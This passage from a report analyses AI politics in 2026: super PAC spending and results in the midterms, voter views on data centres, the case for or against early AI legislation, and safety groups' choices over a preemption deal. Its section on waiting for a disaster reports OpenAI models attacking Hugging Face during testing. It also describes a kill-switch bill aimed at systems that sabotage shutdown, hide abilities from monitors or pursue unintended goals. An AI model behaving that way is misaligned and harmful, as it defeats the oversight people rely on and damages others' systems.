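Bores lost by only about four points, so Leading the Future's advertisements may still have caused his defeat. They may also have helped him by making him better known as an opponent of the AI industry. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Neither account can be proved, because nobody knows how he would have done without the advertisements.

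The result changed little about how the district's representative will vote on AI, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either company (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

Other politicians could conclude from the race that sponsoring a frontier AI law may bring an $8 million campaign against them, but may also bring even more money in support. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to send such signals. In an article on Encode's website, Carson calls the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money the safety side could raise. He was defending his own group's record, but Leading the Future's donors did start to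 leave. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

### The November totals

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
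| Best-known success | Bores's defeat | The election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel |
| Best-known failure | South Carolina's Senate race | Bores's defeat |

NDTV Profit published these totals a few days after the election. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including the Senate race in Mississippi, so it may finish with as many as 43 wins. The spending totals also include races outside Congress, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that, according to federal filings, all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on House and Senate races.

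Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't mean that it influenced more races, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by backing safe candidates. One that backed 40 certain winners and eight candidates who lost close races would have a success rate of 83% without having changed any result. Similarly, Fairshake's candidates in 2026 won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

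Leading the Future also spread its money among safe seats, especially in the general election, where it spent about $10 million. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. The networks had spent far more in primaries, where a few million dollars can make an unknown candidate familiar to voters.

The national swing to the Democrats distorts the comparison further. By 1 December they had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and control of the Senate. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Republicans who lost may therefore have done so for reasons unrelated to AI.

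The swing lowered Public First's win rate in particular. By July it had backed candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Several Republicans it had helped through primaries then lost in November, including Rhett Marques in Alabama, whose primary campaign had received $960,000 in support from the network.

Public First's successes call for the same caution. Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act, unseated a Republican congressman in a very good year for Democrats. Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, also won a House seat. Congress will gain two members who know how to write an AI law, but they might have won without Public First. Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", attributing the results to voters' views on AI, but the swing toward Democrats could also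 explain them.

### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the general election. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state President Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

Reports differ on how much the network spent on Graham. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives over $2 million, which covers American Mission alone. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives $4.8 million, which also includes money from Building the Future, a newer super PAC closely linked to the network. White and NDTV Profit both give about $4.1 million. Neither explains the difference, which may come from the date of the filings they used.

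Graham's defeat shows that a few million dollars could not save a Republican in a bad year, even in a Republican state. It is only weak evidence that voters wanted stricter rules for frontier AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andrews's technology programme included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

### Will the winners vote as their backers hope?

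Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed don't share its aims. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation, which the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". A super PAC that picks candidates because they are likely to win will often support people who have no firm position on AI or who disagree with its own.

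The money may still help block a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman hinted at this after the election by mentioning the Senate's 60-vote rule. Allies in both parties could help the network remove a clause or delay a vote, even if they wouldn't openly oppose regulation.

### What voters said about AI

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other reports say the question also covered AI. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good.

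Voters were still more concerned about the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy than about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres mattered a great deal to over half of voters but were not their most important issue. People can call many issues "major" when a pollster asks about each in turn. When Blue Rose Research compared 39 issues earlier in the year, AI had risen faster than any other but ranked 29th.

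Politicians clearly expected voters to care about data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development". He later announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres, but he still lost. Across the country, voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to restrict data centres or related construction.

People often oppose data centres because of the effects of the buildings themselves. An August survey asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers.

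In the survey, opponents of data centres were also more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. That doesn't show which came first. Some people may have chosen a Democrat because they opposed data centres, while others may have turned against data centres because the Democrat they already liked was campaigning against them.

None of these pollsters asked whether developers should have to test models for loss of control, hire outside auditors or stop a dangerous release. Their polls are good evidence that siding with the AI industry had become risky for politicians, but not that voters would punish a politician for opposing the FRONTIER Act.

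The industry may have drawn some of that attention itself. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the groups' fundraising had made AI a more visible issue. If Culpepper is right that business loses power as voters start to pay attention, Leading the Future's campaign could have weakened its donors' position even where its candidates won. Data centres would probably have attracted attention without the campaign.

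### What the new Congress has promised

The new Congress meets in January 2027. As of 1 December, its incoming leaders had promised investigations more than laws. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats plan to examine whether AI companies disclose safety incidents, how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and why the Trump administration allowed sales of advanced chips to China.

House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. They plan to help write AI bills and to gather information quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Unlike a committee, a caucus cannot approve bills or compel companies to testify.

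Democrats don't yet agree on which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one because it would take work away from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House. He lost the contest for party leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on the idea.

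States may act sooner, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and can pass AI laws there without Republican votes, unless Congress stops them.

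## Is a contested proposal better than no proposal?

People who campaign for a frontier AI law or a weapons treaty often expect to lose. A campaign may still be worthwhile if a defeat leads to a weaker law later, or if opponents would otherwise write the rules themselves. But campaigns cost money, and they can provoke a backlash that leaves their supporters worse off.

### A comparison with invented numbers

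Acting is better than doing nothing if

pV + (1 − p)qW > c + rB

A contested proposal is better than no proposal if pV + (1 − p)qW > c + rB. Here p is the chance that the proposal passes, and V is its value if it does. If it fails, q is the chance that the defeat leads to a weaker law worth W. The campaign costs c, and r is the chance of a backlash that does harm B, such as a federal law that displaces existing state rules.

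As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing and would be worth 100 points. If it is defeated, there is a 40% chance that the defeat leads to a later law worth 30. The campaign subtracts 2 points, and a backlash would subtract 40. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 30, or 20.8. If the chance of a backlash is 20%, the expected loss is 2 + 0.2 × 40, or 10, and the campaign is worthwhile. If the chance is 60%, the expected loss rises to 26 and doing nothing is better. The expected benefit and loss are equal when the chance of a backlash is 47%.

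In this example, slightly more than half the benefit comes from what happens after a defeat. If defeats never led to later laws, the campaign would be worthwhile only when the chance of a backlash was below 20%. Supporters of a bill that will probably fail therefore need evidence that failed bills are useful.

The formula also assumes that doing nothing is worth zero. Doing nothing is worth less than zero if other people then write worse rules, and more than zero if waiting would produce a better proposal. A campaign should accept more risk of a backlash in the first case and less in the second.

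| If nobody acts | Value of doing nothing | Acting is better if the chance of a backlash is below |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents write the rules | −5 | 59.5% |
| Nothing changes | 0 | 47% |
| A better proposal comes later | 10 | 22% |

Both q and r should include only what the campaign causes. This excludes the harm from preemption that the industry would have asked for anyway and the benefit of a later law that would have passed anyway.

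### What followed the veto of SB 1047?

California's SB 1047 is the best example of a defeated proposal that led to a law. After vetoing it, Governor Newsom asked experts for a report, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) shaped the law that followed, SB 53. He would have had much less reason to ask for the report if nobody had sent him a bill. Senator Wiener had also learned from SB 1047 which clauses the companies and the governor would resist.

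The veto was not the only reason SB 53 passed. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. One reason, according to an interview by Rob Wiblin, was that he had since been impressed by "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. SB 53 also required much less. If Wiener had started with a bill like SB 53, it might have passed a year earlier, although OpenAI lobbied even against SB 53.

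No comparable evidence shows that SB 1047 provoked the campaign for preemption. The timing would fit, since Adam Thierer proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in the same year, but the moratorium that reached the Senate in 2025 covered far more than frontier AI. Companies would have had reason to want it without SB 1047, and the vetoed bill imposed no requirements on them. Showing that SB 1047 was the cause would require evidence that the moratorium's drafters acted because of it.

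Anton Leicht worried about a different kind of backlash. If even California could not adopt a fairly modest safety bill, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for one was weak. New York and Illinois later passed frontier AI laws, so the veto evidently did not discourage every other state.

A successful proposal can also provoke a backlash. Alex Bores's work on the RAISE Act made him Leading the Future's first target. Leicht argues that the resulting fight between the two super PAC networks made politicians wary of AI as a subject, and that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on it. If so, every later AI bill will be harder to pass, including ones the industry would accept.

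### Can a radical group help a moderate one?

A demand that fails might still help by making a milder one look reasonable. Researchers who study social movements call this a positive radical flank effect. Radicals can also hurt milder demands by discrediting the whole movement.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with one of several descriptions of another group in the same movement. They supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates then seemed less radical by comparison.

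Radical tactics produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not. AI safety advocates usually make strict demands by ordinary means such as lobbying, so the experiments give little support to the idea that asking for a ban on dangerous models makes the public more willing to accept audits. The experiments also measured public opinion, while much of the bargaining over an AI bill takes place between legislators and lobbyists, who may react differently.

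Other experiments found less consistent benefits. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants invented newspaper articles about protests. Among 485 participants who read about a British campaign for sustainable university catering, the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. Among 455 who read about an American campaign against fracking, it reduced support for the radicals instead. People who already sympathised with a movement's aims reacted more strongly to its tactics.

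A moderate group can also benefit while support for its cause falls. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property made people identify less with the movement and reduced support for its cause. If activists damaged a data centre, a moderate AI safety group might look more reasonable while fewer people wanted AI laws.

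### The case for waiting

Ball told Wiblin in September 2025 that he thought general superintelligence had an 80–90% chance of arriving within 20 years. But he objects to early regulation because it "invites path dependency", meaning that companies and agencies organise themselves around the first rules, which limits later choices.

Ball's main example is open models, which anyone can download and modify. A safety law might make them too risky for companies to release. If the greatest danger turns out to be that a few AI companies become too powerful, the law would have removed one of the best checks on those companies. Ball admits that open models might turn out to be terrible, but he thinks nobody yet knows enough to settle the question by law.

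An article in Lawfare makes a similar argument from the early history of lifts. Courts and legislators responded to public fear with many rules, even though inventors had repeatedly shown that lifts could be safe. The article warns that legal mistakes are hard to correct and that investors then put money into compliance.

A rule can also guard against the wrong danger. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht compares premature AI regulation to the British defence of Singapore in the Second World War. Heavy guns protected the island against an attack from the sea, but the Japanese army came by land from the north. Similarly, a law centred on testing models before release could miss harm that a model does inside the company before its release.

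These arguments are strongest against ambitious laws that are hard to change. Ball himself says governments "can do small things now", and he supported SB 53. Legislators can also write an expiry date into a law, as Obernolte and Trahan did in their June 2026 draft. This makes it easier to drop a bad rule, but it also gives opponents another chance to defeat a good one.

Waiting is harder to defend for autonomous weapons. Governments learn more about the weapons each year, but armies also buy more of them and would have to give up more under a ban. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because hardly anyone had bought them. Ball told Wiblin that human oversight of automated military systems seemed the most tractable subject for international cooperation. Fourteen months later, the conference in Geneva could not agree to use the word "negotiate".

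### How much evidence does a law need?

While California was debating SB 1047, academics, executives and politicians began calling for "evidence-based" AI policy. Transformer observed that they were implying SB 1047 was not based on evidence. In his veto message, Newsom also asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers described scientific understanding of AI's risks as "quite limited" and warned that major laws passed without better understanding could do more harm than good. They argued that governments should hold evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting policies that commit them heavily. They also wanted researchers to study marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. For example, restricting a chatbot achieves little if a search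 engine already gives a would-be poisoner the same instructions.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence it requires. Companies know most about their own systems but have reasons to keep failures private. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Past success is also a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew safely nine times before it broke apart.

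Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose, including one who was a vice president at Meta. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. The researchers also asked for more transparency about AI, which a company trying to hide its failures would not want.

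The most useful part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how developers work and what they must record. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutritional information on packets is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 suitable measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. In February 2025, they credited the United States with only one, a government institute for AI safety.

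They probably underestimate how hard it is to pass process rules. They describe the harm from covering a few extra companies as "practically negligible" because it amounts to more paperwork. But outside audits are process rules, and trade groups fought them in three states. Members of Congress may also demand a major concession in return for a process rule, such as a freeze on state laws.

The two camps have since moved closer. Five of the 17 researchers, including Bommasani, helped write the report that shaped SB 53. Members of the original group have also called for compulsory disclosure of safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. They now favour deciding in advance what a government will do if particular evidence appears. People can agree on such a rule whether they expect AI to help build biological weapons next year or doubt it ever will. Companies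 made similar promises in 2023, but they could change them at will.

The remaining dispute is mainly over whether governments should already be able to stop a release. A lack of evidence is a weak reason to delay an incident-reporting law.

### Does delay make success more likely?

Jason Green-Lowe thinks that advocates who wait to make a proposal will face the same opposition later. In 2024, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists. A bill takes months to pass through hearings, committees and two chambers, so those lobbyists will notice it whenever it is introduced. In his view, a proposal only makes existing opposition visible.

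If he is right, r in the formula is small, because most of the backlash would have come anyway. But he shows only that companies would notice every bill, and they don't oppose every bill equally. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the audits in Illinois. A campaign can therefore affect how much opposition it meets by choosing what to ask for and sometimes when.

Green-Lowe also argues that advocates improve mainly with practice, and that they need allies who already trust them. A group that spends five years on research will still be inexperienced when it starts lobbying. He thinks AI will change faster, so he does not expect legislators to find it easier to regulate later. People who have warned of disaster for years without proposing a law may seem insincere.

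He uses a calculation to argue for acting now. He estimates that the rules his organisation proposed would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government about $60 million. If a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, so even a small chance of success would justify a large campaign.

But by the same arithmetic, a badly designed law or a political backlash that raised the chance of that catastrophe by 0.1% would cost $1 trillion. Very high stakes make the cost of the campaign unimportant, but they don't determine whether a proposal is more likely to help or to do damage. Green-Lowe is confident that the best available policies would help, partly because they require only that a developer consult someone else before releasing an expensive model. That confidence is easier to share for audits than for a law restricting the kinds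 of models that companies may build.

### Waiting for a disaster

Some people expect governments to act once AI has caused visible harm, and think campaigning before then is largely wasted. The incidents of 2026 are an early test of this view.

On 12 June, before the summer's most serious incident, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, because it was concerned about the model's hacking abilities. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the government was caught by surprise and improvised with powers that Congress never designed for AI. Anthropic had no established procedure for contesting the decision. The episode suggests that a government without an AI law may still restrict companies, and may do so more abruptly than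 a law would.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

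The department could act if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its abilities from its monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended. It could also act if unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says officials would have to match each order to the danger. They might first tell a company to disable one ability or reduce the system's computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, so there would be no government switch. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Four safety groups, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, backed the bill, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office.

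The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to outsiders. The attack began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. That mismatch and the two-day gap suggest that Lieu and Moran had largely written the bill before they heard of the attack. Having a text ready let them act while the public was paying attention. But they wrote it for the dangers they expected, and they will need to amend it to cover attacks like this one.

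Other proposals followed quickly. The FRONTIER Act, which included a power to suspend a dangerous model, appeared on the same day as the kill switch bill, and in September OpenAI called for compulsory federal rules. Far less became law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee, Saxena reports, but none had reached the House floor. These bills came from other parts of the June draft and mostly concerned research and education. In late November the kill switch bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted a vote before the end of the year. The main federal response was the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House. At the state level, Governor Newsom signed bills on independent assessors and AI auditors.

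Four months is a short time for Congress. After the Bhopal gas leak of December 1984, Congress took almost two years to pass a law that made American companies disclose their toxic chemicals. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and a worse incident might have forced a vote.

Waiting for a disaster therefore depends on luck. The disaster has to be bad enough to make Congress act but not so bad that the law comes too late. It must also happen when a suitable bill is ready, which means somebody has to write the bill while it has little chance of passing.

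### Should safety groups hold out or settle?

Groups that campaign for AI laws also have to decide when to accept less than they want. They faced that choice in June 2026, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered federal safety rules in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Several leading safety groups rejected the offer.

Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the AI safety groups were making two bets. The first was that they would get a better deal later, as more states passed laws and more voters cared about AI. The second was to commit to the broad coalition that defeated the moratorium in 2025. Unions and child-safety groups in that coalition would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk, so the AI safety groups could not settle without losing them.

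Leicht doesn't call either bet unreasonable, and he concedes that the draft would probably have failed anyway. But he worries about how the groups rejected it. One advertisement by Americans for Responsible Innovation ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children, and he says the campaign never mentioned the draft's safety benefits. A politician who wants to regulate frontier AI but disagrees with the groups on other subjects may decide that proposing a compromise isn't worth the trouble.

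The groups based their objections on the draft's text. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the draft turned today's minimum standards into a maximum, which would stop states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national law "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In his view, the states had already done more on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would.

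Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with parts of both positions. He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thinks it would have done more harm than good as written. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No existing preemption law contains that phrase, so nobody could predict which laws the courts would strike down. The draft also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate.

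Bullock thinks most of the AI safety community would have supported the draft, or at least stayed neutral, if it had displaced only the state laws that its own rules replaced. He also sees a risk in holding out. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. He expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and withdraw the licences of careless ones, but it would need years to build the staff and knowledge, and each year without a federal law delays that work.

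People with the same aims can disagree about this, as another set of invented numbers shows. Suppose the deal is worth 40 points more than the state laws it would displace and has a 30% chance of passing. Its expected value is 12. If the groups think a bill worth 100 points has a 10% chance of passing, holding out for it has an expected value of 10, so they should settle. If they think that bill has a 20% chance, the expected value is 20 and they should hold out. If they agree with Bullock that the deal as written is worth less than the state laws, they should reject it however likely it is to pass.

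The terms have improved so far. The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks after the draft, would displace fewer state laws. Criticism of the draft is a better explanation for that change than the attack on Hugging Face. The draft's sponsors had asked for comments, while OpenAI disclosed the attack only two days before the bill appeared, too late to explain the change. In November Trahan went further and offered to spare stricter state laws. By then her party had won control of Congress, which may have mattered more than anything the safety groups had done.

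Better terms could make the bill less likely to pass. Without Obernolte's support, it will be harder to find the Republican votes the bill needs in the Senate. Meanwhile, state laws remain in force, so safety groups lose less by waiting than they would if there were no rules.

Supporters of a weapons treaty made the opposite choice in Geneva, giving up their main demands on the last night. If the conference had ended without agreement, they would have had no mandate, whereas American safety groups could return to the same bill a few weeks later.

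Lawmakers can also reject a draft and still negotiate over it. Bullock opposed the draft as written but listed the changes that would win his support. Lieu similarly told Broadband Breakfast in 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones if Congress set a "reasonable standard", and he has since said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. Sponsors who hear only that preemption is unacceptable have no reason to narrow it, because narrowing it would gain them no votes.
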